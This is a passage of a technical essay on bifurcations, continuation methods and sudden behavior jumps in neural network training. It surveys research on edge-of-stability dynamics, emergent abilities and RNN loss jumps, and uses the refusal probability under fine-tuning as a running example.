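When H is invertible, this matrix is invertible exactly when db/dλ is nonzero. It can also be invertible at a fold if the readout changes along the flat direction.

In the toy model, let the readout be the second weight and the threshold be 0.5. Newton's method, started from the solution at λ = 0.8, where the second weight is 0.29, gives λ = 0.968 after one step and 0.909 after two. The second value is correct to three decimal places.

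If a second setting, such as the strength of weight decay, also varies, continuation could trace the curve of settings at which the refusal probability equals c. The toy model has no bifurcation, so none of this requires one.

A sudden collapse of refusals can have four causes. The branch may have ended or lost its stability. The branch may be smooth but the readout steep. Noise or an overly fast change in λ may have pushed training off a branch that still exists. Another solution may have become better than the old one while both persist.

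### The branch ends or loses stability

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, describe abrupt transitions with the equation

dx/dt = f(x, λ(t)) + σξ(t),

where x is the state of the system, λ changes over time, and ξ is random noise of strength σ. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the state that the system has been following loses stability because an eigenvalue of the linearized equation reaches zero. For gradient descent with very small steps, f is −∇L, so this happens when the smallest relevant Hessian eigenvalue reaches zero.

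If a network has many flat directions from the start, its smallest eigenvalue is zero everywhere and can't be used to detect a bifurcation. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* therefore adds a regularization term that gives the flat directions of its two-layer network a curvature α. The smallest eigenvalue then starts at α and falls as λ rises, reaching zero at a λ roughly proportional to α. The location of such a bifurcation thus depends partly on the strength of the regularization.

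Gradient descent with a finite step size η can also lose stability when the curvature is too high. Near a minimum, each step multiplies a deviation along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh. The deviation shrinks only if h lies between 0 and 2/η. With η = 0.1 the upper limit is 20, and at a curvature of 21 each step overshoots the minimum and lands 10% further away on the other side. The minimum still exists, but gradient descent cannot settle there. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability in deep learning* (2023) tested this by training a network nearly to convergence and then raising η. Minima with a curvature above 2/η did not attract gradient descent.

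Crossing this upper limit does not always produce a visible jump, however. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the largest curvature usually hovers just above 2/η during full-batch training, while the loss fluctuates over short periods but falls over long ones. Farid measured several eigenvalues 5% to 14% above the limit in a small transformer, and training did not diverge. He calls a loss spike a bifurcation only if he can show that a parameter crosses a stability threshold.

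The visible change can also come well after the solution loses stability. Suppose λ rises steadily during training, and the growth rate of a small deviation rises with it from −0.1 to 0.1 per step over 200 steps. The solution becomes unstable at step 100, when the growth rate passes zero. By then the deviation has shrunk by a factor of about 150, and it doesn't regain its original size until step 200. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives such a delay for optimizers near a minimum and shows that it also depends on noise, which can keep the deviation from shrinking as much.

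### The readout is steep

Suppose the probability of refusal is a logistic function of a margin m,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20m)),

and m moves linearly from −1 to 1 as λ goes from 0 to 1. The probability is 10% at m = −0.11 and 90% at m = 0.11. It therefore rises from 10% to 90% between λ = 0.445 and λ = 0.555, or over about 0.11 of the path. A developer with checkpoints at λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 would see refusals go from 2% to 98%. Moving m the other way gives an equally sudden loss of refusals.

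The weights in this example can move at a constant speed, and the Hessian can stay far from singular. The log-odds of refusal, ln(p/(1−p)), equals 20m and rises in a straight line from −20 to 20. Its values at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, −16 and −12, are enough to predict that it will cross zero at λ = 0.5. Counting refusals in sampled answers would not reveal this trend, because at λ = 0.1 the model refuses about once in nine million attempts. The developer has to read the probabilities directly from the model.

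On a straight line between two models, a jump in behavior can only come from behavior changing steeply with the weights, because the weights move at constant speed and do not solve any equation that could bifurcate.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied sudden jumps in real fine-tuning runs. They trained five small language models on ten sentences whose correct next word has a close synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". After every gradient step, they computed a score that combines the predicted probabilities with the similarity between the words' embeddings, the model's vectors for those words. On some sentences, most of the change in this score happened in a single step.

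They attribute the jumps to the softmax function, which turns the model's raw scores for each word (logits) into probabilities. The gap between the correct word's logit and its rival's can grow smoothly for many steps while the probabilities barely change. In their illustration, there are 100 other words with the same logit, and the correct word's probability reaches one half only when its logit is about 4.6 higher than theirs.

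To test whether a sudden reorganization of the embeddings caused the jumps, they repeated the training with LoRA adapters, which leave the embeddings frozen. Jumps still occurred, so moving embeddings cannot be the cause. A sudden change in the weights that were still training remains possible, although their explanation based on the logit gap does not require one. With LoRA, all ten sentences still jumped in LLaMA-3.2-1B and none did in SmolLM-360M, a difference they could not explain.

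### Training leaves a branch that still exists

In rate-induced tipping, as Sevinchan and colleagues define it, λ changes too quickly for the system to keep up with a solution that remains stable throughout. Here is an example with one weight:

L(θ, λ) = u³/3 − u, where u = θ − λ.

The minimum is at θ = λ + 1 and always has curvature 2. There is a maximum at θ = λ − 1, and below it the loss decreases without limit as θ decreases. In this example λ can be any number, and changing it shifts the whole loss curve sideways.

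With very small steps, gradient descent pulls the weight towards the minimum at a speed of 1 − u², which is at most 1. If λ rises at a speed of 0.5, the weight falls behind until u = 0.71, where its speed is also 0.5, and from then on it keeps up. If λ rises at a speed of 2, the weight cannot keep up, so it drops behind the maximum after λ has moved by about 3.1 and never returns. The curvature is 2 everywhere along the branch, so testing the Hessian there would give no warning of this.

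Ordinary fine-tuning switches from the old data to the new data at once instead of raising λ slowly. The run may therefore end in a different solution from the one that continuation would find at λ = 1, even if the branch has no fold.

Noise from random training batches can have the same effect at a fixed λ if a series of updates happens to carry the weights out of a minimum. Near a fold, this makes the jump happen before λ reaches the fold, and at a different λ in each run.

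Common warning signs of a jump, such as rising variance and slower recovery from disturbances, depend on a gradual loss of stability. Sevinchan and colleagues note that these signs can fail when noise or the rate of change causes the jump.

### Another solution becomes better

Two minima can exist over the same range of λ and switch which one is lower, as they do at λ = 0 in the cubic example. A slow sweep of λ passes that point without a jump. But someone who trains a new model from scratch at each λ, and usually reaches the lower minimum, will see the result jump there.

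Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a threshold in the share of data that may have this cause. They trained language models on a mixture of web text and synthetic biographies and measured how many biographical facts each model memorized. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but about 80% of them at 40%. A model with 70 million parameters had still memorized almost none at 20% after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The transition also appeared in the validation loss, which is continuous, so it is not just a result of counting exact answers.

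The proposed explanation for the jump is limited capacity. The best model uses each unit of capacity where it reduces the total loss most. Suppose one unit reduces the loss on biographies by 3 or the loss on web text by 1. In a mixture with a share r of biographies, using the unit on biographies reduces the total loss more when 3r > 1 − r, or r > 0.25. If these values are the same for every unit, the best allocation switches entirely from web text to biographies at r = 0.25.

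The theory concerns the best possible model at each share of biographies, so it does not establish whether the old solution survives as a local minimum beyond the threshold. To find out, one would have to start from a model that has not learned the biographies, raise their share slowly, and see whether it starts learning them at that threshold or later.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, provide more direct evidence that different kinds of solution can coexist. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. With 5% questions, most models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, the models split into two groups, one near zero and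 one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. With a single run per mixture, scores would have jumped at a percentage of questions that depended on the random seed, even though the share of successful runs could be rising gradually.

### Training for a finite number of steps

Strictly speaking, a bifurcation concerns stationary points, or what training approaches after infinitely many steps. Real fine-tuning stops after perhaps a few thousand. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, write training as a chain of updates,

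s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z),

where s_t contains the weights and the optimizer's internal variables after t steps, and z contains settings such as the weights of the training examples. If each update is a smooth function of s_t and z, so is the result of any finite number of updates, by the chain rule. With the starting point, the order of the data and all other random choices fixed, the final weights therefore vary smoothly with λ. A jump measured between two such endpoints is a very steep slope, and training at enough intermediate values of λ would reveal every stage of it.

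The slope can be extremely steep. If a small difference grows by 10% per step, it is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, so a difference of 0.00001 becomes 0.14. Engstrom and colleagues found that computing the derivative of a standard training run with respect to its settings often gives infinite or useless values. They modify the training procedure until its results respond more evenly to the settings. For an image classifier, widening the network, moving the normalization layers and scaling down the final output all helped.

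They measure smoothness by comparing three training runs, at z, z + hv and z + 2hv, where v is a direction in the space of settings and h is a small step. If the weights that changed most moved in the same direction in both steps, the slope from the first pair of runs is a reasonable guide to the slope from the second. A developer could do the same with runs at λ, λ + h and λ + 2h before relying on any predicted slope.

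Whether the endpoint varies smoothly with λ also depends on how λ enters the training. If λ is the probability that each example comes from the new data rather than the old, a tiny change in λ can swap one example for another, which makes the endpoint jump. Including both kinds of data in every batch and weighting the old data's loss by 1−λ and the new data's by λ avoids this. Activation functions with a corner, such as ReLU, are not smooth everywhere, but the endpoint can still vary continuously.

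Longer training can help to interpret a steep slope. On a smooth, stable branch, the slope of the endpoint approaches θ′ as the number of steps grows. If λ instead determines which of two minima the run reaches, the slope at the dividing value keeps growing, and the endpoint approaches a true jump. Gu and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to memorize a fixed share of the biographies grew linearly with 1/r for large r, but at least exponentially for small r. Part of the threshold they measured may therefore reflect their limited training time.

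### Are sudden abilities artifacts of the metric?

Researchers who compare models of different sizes have disagreed over a similar question. Some abilities, called emergent, seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, accuracy is approximately p^L. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

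"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on the BIG-Bench benchmark appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. Rescoring the same arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens showed that performance improved smoothly with size. With larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance under exact match.

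*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general argument that a benchmark reporting how often a continuous score exceeds a threshold can change sharply even if the score's distribution moves smoothly. The argument doesn't require the varied parameter to be model size, so it applies equally to λ.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that exact match is often what people care about. The answer to 15 + 23 should be 38, and partial credit for 37 is a poor measure of whether a model can add. He also points to a transliteration task where the cross-entropy loss, a continuous metric, still has a large kink. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise disputes that the jumps disappear when the metric changes. Zhao and colleagues found that their two groups of models remained separate when they replaced accuracy with a continuous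 loss. The choice of metric therefore explains many sudden changes but not all.

If fine-tuning makes a model start to help with dangerous requests, that is a problem even if its log-odds changed smoothly, and the threshold equation b(θ) = c is useful whatever the cause. But the cause determines whether developers get a warning. They may be able to predict the crossing several checkpoints ahead if the log-odds curve is smooth, whereas a jump caused by noise may come without notice.

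A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. If 100 prompts each switch abruptly from refusal to compliance at different values of λ, the average refusal rate declines gradually. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated the total training loss into groups of similar examples and found abrupt improvements that the overall curve had hidden. Developers should therefore examine readouts for individual prompts or small groups as well as the average.

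### Tests that tell the causes apart

The test that needs the least compute is to recompute a continuous readout on existing checkpoints. If the jump becomes a steady slope, more training runs may be unnecessary. Otherwise, the developer can sweep λ up and down, letting training settle at each value. A gap between the upward and downward jumps suggests hysteresis, but it can also come from training lagging behind λ. Slower sweeps shrink a gap caused by lag, but a gap between two folds remains as long as noise is weak. Some bifurcations, including the symmetric pitchfork, produce no gap.

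The Hessian test must use the last solution before the jump and ignore directions that affect neither the data gradient nor the readout. The table shows what to expect from each cause alone, but a real jump may have several causes.

| Test | Branch folds or loses stability | Steep readout | Noise or fast change of λ | Another solution becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest relevant Hessian eigenvalue | Approaches zero before the jump | Can stay well above zero | Can stay well above zero | Positive at both solutions |
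| Sweeps in both directions | Two different jump points at folds | Same crossing point both ways | Jump points vary with noise or speed | Each sweep stays on its own solution past the point where the order changes |
| Continuous readout | Usually still jumps | Changes gradually | Usually still jumps | Usually still differs between the solutions |
| Slower sweep | Jump remains, close to the fold | No effect | Removes jumps caused by speed, but gives noise more time to act | No jump without noise |
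| Repeated seeds | Similar jump point if all runs follow the same branch | Similar crossing point | Noise scatters the jump points | Fresh runs can form two groups whose sizes change with λ |

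## Have path-following methods worked on neural networks?

Path-following has worked on small networks, most convincingly when researchers already knew where the fold or transition was. Researchers tracked only one behavior along the path, the network's accuracy on its task.

### Networks that represent the solution of an equation

The clearest successes involve networks trained to solve a differential equation. *Neural networks for bifurcation and linear stability analysis of steady states* (Shahab and Susanto, 2024) uses the Bratu equation, a standard test problem. In one dimension, its steady states satisfy u″ + Ce^u = 0 between x = 0 and x = 1, with u = 0 at both ends. An exact formula gives each solution in terms of a number ω, where C = 8ω²/cosh²ω. This expression peaks at about 3.514, so the branch of solutions folds there. At C = 3 there are two solutions, which reach 0.64 and 1.98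 at the midpoint, and above C = 3.514 there are none.

The network takes a position x and returns u(x), and its loss is the average squared error in the equation. One architecture in the paper has two inputs, four hidden layers of 20 neurons, and 1,341 weights. Shahab and colleagues apply the same idea to lattices. They use a secant predictor on the weights and the parameter together, then retrain both until they satisfy the equation and the arclength constraint. Shahab and Susanto report more accurate bifurcation diagrams than they got from a conventional finite-difference method.

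However, this fold occurs in the solutions of the differential equation, not in the training of the network. The loss also makes the problem easier because, unlike a language model's loss, it is zero at every solution of the equation, stable or unstable. A method that only minimizes the loss can therefore find both kinds of solution.

### Pseudo-arclength training

Other researchers have used continuation to train a network, by starting from an easier training problem and gradually changing it into the real one. *A homotopy training algorithm for fully connected neural networks* (2019) starts from a trained network with one hidden layer and follows its minimum to a network with two. Pathak and Paffenroth keep the layers and change the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input:

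h(z) = (1−λ)z + λσ(z),

where σ is a standard nonlinear function such as the sigmoid. At λ = 0 the network is linear. They also tried varying the brightness of the training images instead. The images were handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, shrunk to 6×6 pixels.

Their method is a version of pseudo-arclength continuation that needs no Hessian. A secant predictor extends the path, and Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, serves as the corrector. To keep the next point on the plane at right angles to the path, they add a penalty to the loss, printed as

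γ(Δθ·θ̇ + Δλ·λ̇).

If Δθ and Δλ are distances from the predicted point, the bracket is zero on the plane, positive ahead of it and negative behind it. The optimizer can therefore lower the total by moving backwards. Squaring the bracket would fix this. (If the distances are from the last solution, the bracket also needs the term −Δs.)

Even with a squared penalty, minimizing the loss over θ and λ together can lead away from the branch. Points on the branch need a zero gradient only in θ, but the optimizer will also change λ to lower the loss. In the earlier cubic example, a step of 0.2 from θ = −0.7 should reach (θ, λ) = (−0.486, 0.371). Joint minimization at the same distance along the tangent ends at (−0.201, −0.235), where the gradient in θ is 0.43. According to the paper's text, the corrector adapts λ, but the printed update changes only θ. Changing only θ would avoid this error, but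 a corrector that holds λ fixed cannot pass a fold. The code behind the results may differ from the printed algorithm.

The table gives their results for a three-layer autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, and a one-layer digit classifier. It lists losses on both training and test data.

| Method | Setup | Autoencoder loss | Classifier loss | Classifier test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
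| Adam | ReLU | 0.0421 / 0.0422 | 0.64 / 0.675 | 0.78 |
| Adam | Sigmoid | 0.0452 / 0.0458 | – | – |
| Natural-parameter | Linear to ReLU | 0.042 / 0.042 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.814 |
| Natural-parameter | Linear to sigmoid | 0.0401 / 0.0401 | – | – |
| Natural-parameter | Brightness | 0.0401 / 0.0402 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.827 |
| Pseudo-arclength | Linear to ReLU | 0.040 / 0.040 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.834 |
| Pseudo-arclength | Linear to sigmoid | 0.0398 / 0.0399 | – | – |
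| Pseudo-arclength | Brightness | 0.0398 / 0.0398 | 0.759 / 0.731 | 0.772 |

Pseudo-arclength training beat Adam on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, the classifier with varying brightness, its accuracy was 0.772, compared with 0.78 for Adam. This failure matters here because varying the data is closer to fine-tuning than varying the activation function is. However, the same change of brightness helped the autoencoder.

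Most of the improvement came from natural-parameter continuation, which cannot pass folds. With the sigmoid, it reduced the autoencoder's test loss from 0.0458 to 0.0401, and the arclength version reduced it to 0.0399. The paper gives no layer widths and no repeated runs, so differences this small may be chance. It doesn't show λ reversing anywhere, so it doesn't demonstrate a fold, and it leaves bifurcation diagrams to future work. The results support gradual training but provide no evidence about changes in behavior.

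### A predicted bifurcation in a two-layer network

Michael Alexander's *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, from March 2026, looks for a bifurcation under a similar change of activation. The network is

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ h(wⱼ·x, λ), with σ = tanh,

with m hidden units and d inputs. The output weights vⱼ are fixed, and training adjusts only the hidden weights wⱼ. The loss is the squared error plus α/2 times the sum of the squared hidden weights.

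At λ = 0 the output depends on the md hidden weights only through the sum Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ, which has d components. The remaining (m−1)d directions are flat except for the curvature α that the regularization adds. Computer-checked proofs cover these two results but not what happens as λ increases.

For λ > 0, each unit in a wider network should contribute less, so its hidden weights should be smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/m. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so changing the activation should have less effect. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue should therefore fall from α at a rate proportional to 1/m, which makes the predicted crossing point λ* proportional to αm.

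The derivation of that rate has a gap. The Hessian is the sum of three parts:

E[JJᵀ] + E[r∇²f] + αI,

where J is the gradient of the network's output, r is its error and E is the average over the data. Alexander attributes the falling eigenvalue to the first part and calls the second negligible when the network fits well. But the curvature that the first part adds in any direction is an average of squares. It can never be negative, so it cannot bring an eigenvalue below α. In the flat directions the squared quantity is zero at λ = 0, so its square has no slope there either.

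The fall must therefore come from the second part, which depends on the linear network's errors. The scaling with width still holds after this correction, because the second derivative of tanh is about −2z near zero and so is also proportional to the hidden weights. Another inconsistency in the printed formulas is that the general formula for the rate gives a rising eigenvalue for tanh, while the special formula for tanh gives a falling one. The paper reports that the special formula matches a direct numerical estimate to 0.02%, which is hard to reconcile with the argument above.

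With 10 hidden units, 5 inputs and α = 0.004, Alexander followed the minimum in steps of 1/400 and calculated all 50 Hessian eigenvalues at each step. The smallest eigenvalue fell from 0.004 and reached zero at λ = 0.721. The loss changed smoothly through this point, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the bifurcation.

In networks of other widths, the crossing λ* rose from 0.37 with 3 units to 0.99 with 15, and networks with 20 or more units had no crossing. The values fit a line of about 0.21 + 0.052m, where m is the number of units, so λ* is linear in width but not proportional to it. The derivation allows for this offset. λ* would be nearly proportional to width only in much wider networks, where the predicted crossing lies beyond λ = 1. The paper's methods section reports different results for α = 0.01, with λ* = 0.01m. That would put the crossing for 10 units at 0.1,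 although in theory a larger α should delay it.

In the networks with 3, 5 and 8 units, the calculation jumped soon after the crossing. With 5 units, the smallest eigenvalue went from −0.0025 to 0.0012 at λ ≈ 0.65. The followed solution had become a saddle, and the optimizer, which can only minimize, moved to a nearby minimum. This is an example of branch jumping, and Alexander takes it as evidence that the bifurcation created new minima.

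### The permutation symmetry argument

Alexander also argues that symmetry can prevent such a bifurcation. Exchanging two hidden units, together with their output weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Alexander claims that a solution in which all units are identical already has flat directions at λ = 0, so no eigenvalue can reach zero later.

The printed proof is inconsistent about whether identical hidden units create a flat direction. It first gives positive curvature when their hidden weights move apart, then concludes that symmetry alone creates no flat direction if the output weights are fixed, and finally obtains one by letting the output weights vary too. But a flat direction can exist even with fixed output weights. A linear network with two hidden units and both output weights fixed at 1 computes (w₁ + w₂)x. Raising w₁ by 0.1 and lowering w₂ by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged,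 so the curvature in that direction is exactly zero. The paper's two-unit experiment also gives zero curvature.

The conclusion about identical units is therefore correct, but symmetry is not the cause. The computer-checked result shows that units with different output weights have just as many flat directions at λ = 0. Regularization removes the flatness in both cases, and an eigenvalue can then cross zero at some λ > 0 even if the units are identical. Symmetry can still break the assumption of a single flat direction, because with m identical units, at least m−1 eigenvalues must reach zero together if they cross in a direction that makes the units differ.

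### Following the tradeoff between two goals

Sebastian Peitz and colleagues have developed continuation for training with two conflicting goals. Bieker, Gebken and Peitz (2020), in *On the Treatment of Optimization Problems with L1 Penalty Terms*, trace the tradeoff between a low training loss and a sparse network, meaning one with many weights equal to zero. The usual approach is to minimize

f(w) + λ‖w‖₁,

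where f is the training loss and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. They instead follow the points that satisfy the first-order condition for a best compromise, and afterwards discard any point that another one beats on both goals.

The condition for a compromise is simple to check. The loss gradients of all nonzero weights must have the same size, and the loss must fall as those weights move further from zero. The gradients of the zero weights can be no larger. The calculation starts with every weight at zero, and the weight with the largest gradient becomes nonzero first. As long as the same weights stay at zero, the path is smooth and an ordinary predictor and corrector can follow it. When a weight becomes zero or nonzero, the path bends sharply but stays continuous, and the program has to work out which directions continue the path. *On the structure of regularization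 paths for piecewise differentiable regularization terms* (2021) suggests that such paths are piecewise smooth for other penalties too.

Their first network had 25 weights and classified irises into three species. Large parts of the tradeoff curve were non-convex, bulging away from the ideal of low loss and high sparsity. Adam runs with many different penalties λ reached only two clusters of solutions. At λ = 0.001, the random starting weights determined which cluster a run reached, and no run found the intermediate solutions.

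The same difficulty could affect fine-tuning, because the mixed loss (1−λ)L_A + λL_B is also a weighted sum of two goals. Suppose three models have losses on the old and new data of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). Their mixed losses are λ, 0.6 and 1−λ. The smaller of λ and 1−λ never exceeds 0.5, so the middle model never has the lowest mixed loss, although neither of the others beats it on both kinds of data. As λ passes 0.5, the best model switches from the first to the third. Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues (2024), in *Common Pitfalls to Avoid While Using Multiobjective Optimization in Machine Learning*, explain the general case geometrically. Minimizing a weighted sum moves a straight line towards lower losses until it just touches the edge of the set of achievable losses, and it cannot touch parts of the edge that curve inwards.

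The non-convex parts also imply folds. Suppose a smooth tradeoff curve gives the new loss as g(a), where a is the old loss. A point on the curve is stationary for the mixed loss if

g′(a) = −(1−λ)/λ.

λ rises with a where the curve is convex and falls where it is concave, so λ has a turning point, or fold, where the curvature changes sign. In the concave part, the stationary point is a maximum along the curve, so gradient descent moves away from it, but pseudo-arclength continuation can pass through. Bieker and colleagues describe the shape of the curve, not folds in λ, but a fold follows wherever a smooth path goes from a convex part to a concave one.

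A developer could look for this by plotting the old loss against the new loss for several fine-tuned models. Akhter and colleagues warn that the axes must be linear, because a convex curve can look non-convex on other scales. They also warn that the two goals may not conflict. In a well-known experiment on learning two digit-recognition tasks at once, they found that the network was capable enough for a single solution to be optimal for both. If a language model can likewise fit both the old and new data optimally, there may be no tradeoff curve to follow.

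Bieker and colleagues also trained a network with 173 weights to tell 3s from 6s in 6×6 images. They computed three separate pieces of the path, but the Adam runs suggested that they had missed a fourth with slightly lower loss and much less sparsity. Symmetries made the path split into branches that were equivalent for both goals, so they followed only the first. They call handling a singular Hessian an open problem.

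*A multiobjective continuation method to compute the regularization path* (Amakor, Sonntag and Peitz, 2023) reports an algorithm that approximates the whole tradeoff curve for networks with millions of parameters, using either exact or stochastic gradients. The abstract of the 2025 journal version still describes the algorithm as very efficient but no longer mentions millions of parameters. If the algorithm works at that size, this is by far the largest of these attempts, though it varies sparsity rather than the training data.

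### Walking at constant loss

Tahir and Katz (2020), in *Numerical Exploration of Training Loss Level-Sets in Deep Neural Networks*, hold the training loss fixed and see what else can change. They train a network to a small loss ε and then move through the set of weights with

L(θ) = ε.

This is one equation in many unknowns, so its solutions form a surface rather than a curve, and the user must choose a direction. They chose the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. The predictor takes the gradient of the squared size of the weights, removes the component along the loss gradient, and steps in the direction opposite to what remains. The corrector reduces the resulting error in the loss without undoing the predictor's step.

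A simple version of their method moves along the circle x² + y² = 1 while reducing x + y. At (0, 1), the gradient of x + y is (1, 1), and removing its component along the circle's gradient (0, 2) leaves (1, 0). A step of 0.1 in the opposite direction leads to (−0.1, 1), slightly outside the circle, and the corrector returns to the circle by lowering y to about 0.995.

Their fully connected MNIST network had about 100,000 weights, and each walk took up to 10,000 steps and kept the training loss within about 0.00001 of its starting value. They compared the final test performance with that of weight decay, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. Each figure is an average over ten runs:

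| Task | Constant-loss walk | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 94.47% | 93.92% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 89.01% | 89.60% |
| CIFAR10 images, convolutional | 36.96% | 35.38% |
| Iris species | 96.67% | 96.67% |
| Car fuel economy (squared error, lower is better) | 5.36 | 9.00 |

The walk did slightly worse on the fully connected MNIST network. The image networks were each trained on only 1,000 examples, which helps explain the low accuracy on CIFAR10.

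The method does not vary a parameter like λ, so it does not locate bifurcations. But it shows that performance on new data can change while the training loss stays almost constant. Other behaviors should be able to change in the same way. For example, replacing the size of the weights with a refusal readout would show how far refusals could fall without a visible change in the fine-tuning loss. The method needs only first derivatives, so it is easier to scale than one that inverts the Hessian. It also needs a nonzero loss gradient, so it cannot start from an exact minimum.

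### Adiabatic fine-tuning

The closest precedent for continuation during fine-tuning comes from quantum physics. In *Adiabatic Fine-Tuning of Neural Quantum States Enables Detection of Phase Transitions*, Hernandes, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) trained networks to represent the lowest-energy state of a chain of spins, which behave like tiny magnets. Each network assigns a number to each arrangement of the spins, and the loss is the energy of the resulting quantum state.

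The first chain Hernandes and colleagues studied had eight spins in a magnetic field of strength h. In an infinitely long chain, the spins line up with their neighbors at low h and lose this order at h = 1, in units of the interaction between neighbors. They raised h from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.025. At each value, they ran 200 training steps, starting from the weights for the previous value. This is natural-parameter continuation, with the last solution as the predictor and a fixed step length. The network had only 72 weights, according to the formula in the paper.

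They then applied principal component analysis to the weights from the whole sweep. The first principal component, which is each network's position along the direction in which the weights vary most, had a clear minimum at h = 1. The analysis used only the weights, without any measurement of how ordered the spins were.

In a second chain, of 12 spins, they varied the ratio of the second-neighbor interaction to the nearest-neighbor interaction from 0 to 1. The minimum was at 0.5, where they say the structure of the system changes. This is weaker evidence than the first chain's minimum at h = 1, because 0.5 is the midpoint of the sweep, whereas the midpoint of the first sweep was 1.5. Even a smooth path can have a minimum at its midpoint. For example, if two weights follow (t, 3t²) as t goes from −1 to 1, the second varies more, so it is the first principal component, and its minimum is at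 t = 0. The ratio 0.5 is special because the ground state there is known exactly, but the phase transition in a long chain is near 0.24.

Even there, the transition is only gradual in a chain of eight spins. The fine-tuned networks' errors in energy also varied more from one value of h to the next when h was low.

### When the transition is not known beforehand

The training procedure can be applied directly to a language model's data mixture by varying the share of new data instead of the magnetic field. Neighboring models would then be similar enough to compare weight by weight, which is much harder for models trained from separate random starts.

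The method for detecting the transition transfers less well. Hernandes and colleagues knew h = 1 was special, so they could recognize the minimum as a sign of it. In an unfamiliar system, a developer would not know whether to look for a minimum, a bend or a sudden movement, or in which component. With many components to choose from, some such feature is likely to appear near any change in behavior the developer already suspects.

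A developer can check a candidate without knowing the answer by repeating the sweep over a different range. If the second chain's minimum is an effect of the midpoint, a sweep from 0 to 0.8 should move it to about 0.4, whereas a real feature of the system should stay at 0.5. A developer could also compare sweeps in opposite directions to test for hysteresis. Hernandes and colleagues ran sweeps in both directions, but their discussion does not use them for this test. A third check is to measure how far the weights move per unit of λ. If this speed stays the same when the steps are halved, the path is probably smooth there, but if the weights move as far in one of the shorter steps as they did in the full step, they may have jumped.

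A trained network could replace the usual rules for shortening and lengthening steps. In *Neural Predictor-Corrector*, Mai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose step lengths and stopping rules for continuation solvers. On one 3D shape alignment task, it reduced iterations from 783 to 169 with similar accuracy. They applied it to problems such as finding the roots of polynomials, so it would need new training before it could control a fine-tuning sweep.

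A feature in the weights also does not show whether any behavior changed, or which one. The sweep would need readouts for refusals and other behaviors at every saved model, and a developer worried about a particular behavior could check its readout more directly than the weights. The weights could then help explain a jump in that readout, or help identify values of λ where other behaviors need testing.

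## Have bifurcations been located in networks while they learn?

Yes, bifurcations have been located in small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. If the weights stay fixed, the activity may settle at a fixed point or into a repeating cycle. Learning changes the weights, and a bifurcation of what the network computes occurs at weights where a fixed point or cycle appears, vanishes or loses stability.

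Training can also bifurcate, in which case the weights are the state, gradient descent updates them, and the settings that vary are the data mixture λ and the step size η. The folds and branch points in earlier sections were of this type. The two types of bifurcation need not occur together, since the weights can change smoothly while the activity they produce changes abruptly.

### Loss jumps in recurrent networks

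Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, studied recurrent networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a version with one neuron, each update multiplies the activity z by one slope if z is positive and by another if it is negative, then adds a constant h. If the slope for positive z is s, there is a fixed point at

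z* = h / (1 − s).

With h = 1, the fixed point is at 10 when s = 0.9 and at 100 when s = 0.99, and it goes to infinity as s approaches 1. Eisenmann and colleagues call this a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. The derivative of z* with respect to s is h/(1−s)², so it grows from 100 to 10,000 as s goes from 0.9 to 0.99. They prove that the gradient of the loss also goes to infinity at such a bifurcation, in networks of any size, which makes training steps far larger than normal.

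In a border-collision bifurcation, a fixed point reaches the corner of the ReLU function. Suppose the slope s is 0.5 for positive z and 1.5 for negative z. With h = 0.1, there is a stable fixed point at 0.2 and an unstable one at −0.2. They meet at zero when h = 0, and neither exists for negative h. According to the paper's second theorem, the loss gradient vanishes at a border collision. In this example, the derivative of z* with respect to s vanishes, but the derivative with respect to h is 2. The theorem as printed covers both kinds of parameter, so it seems to need a further condition for h.

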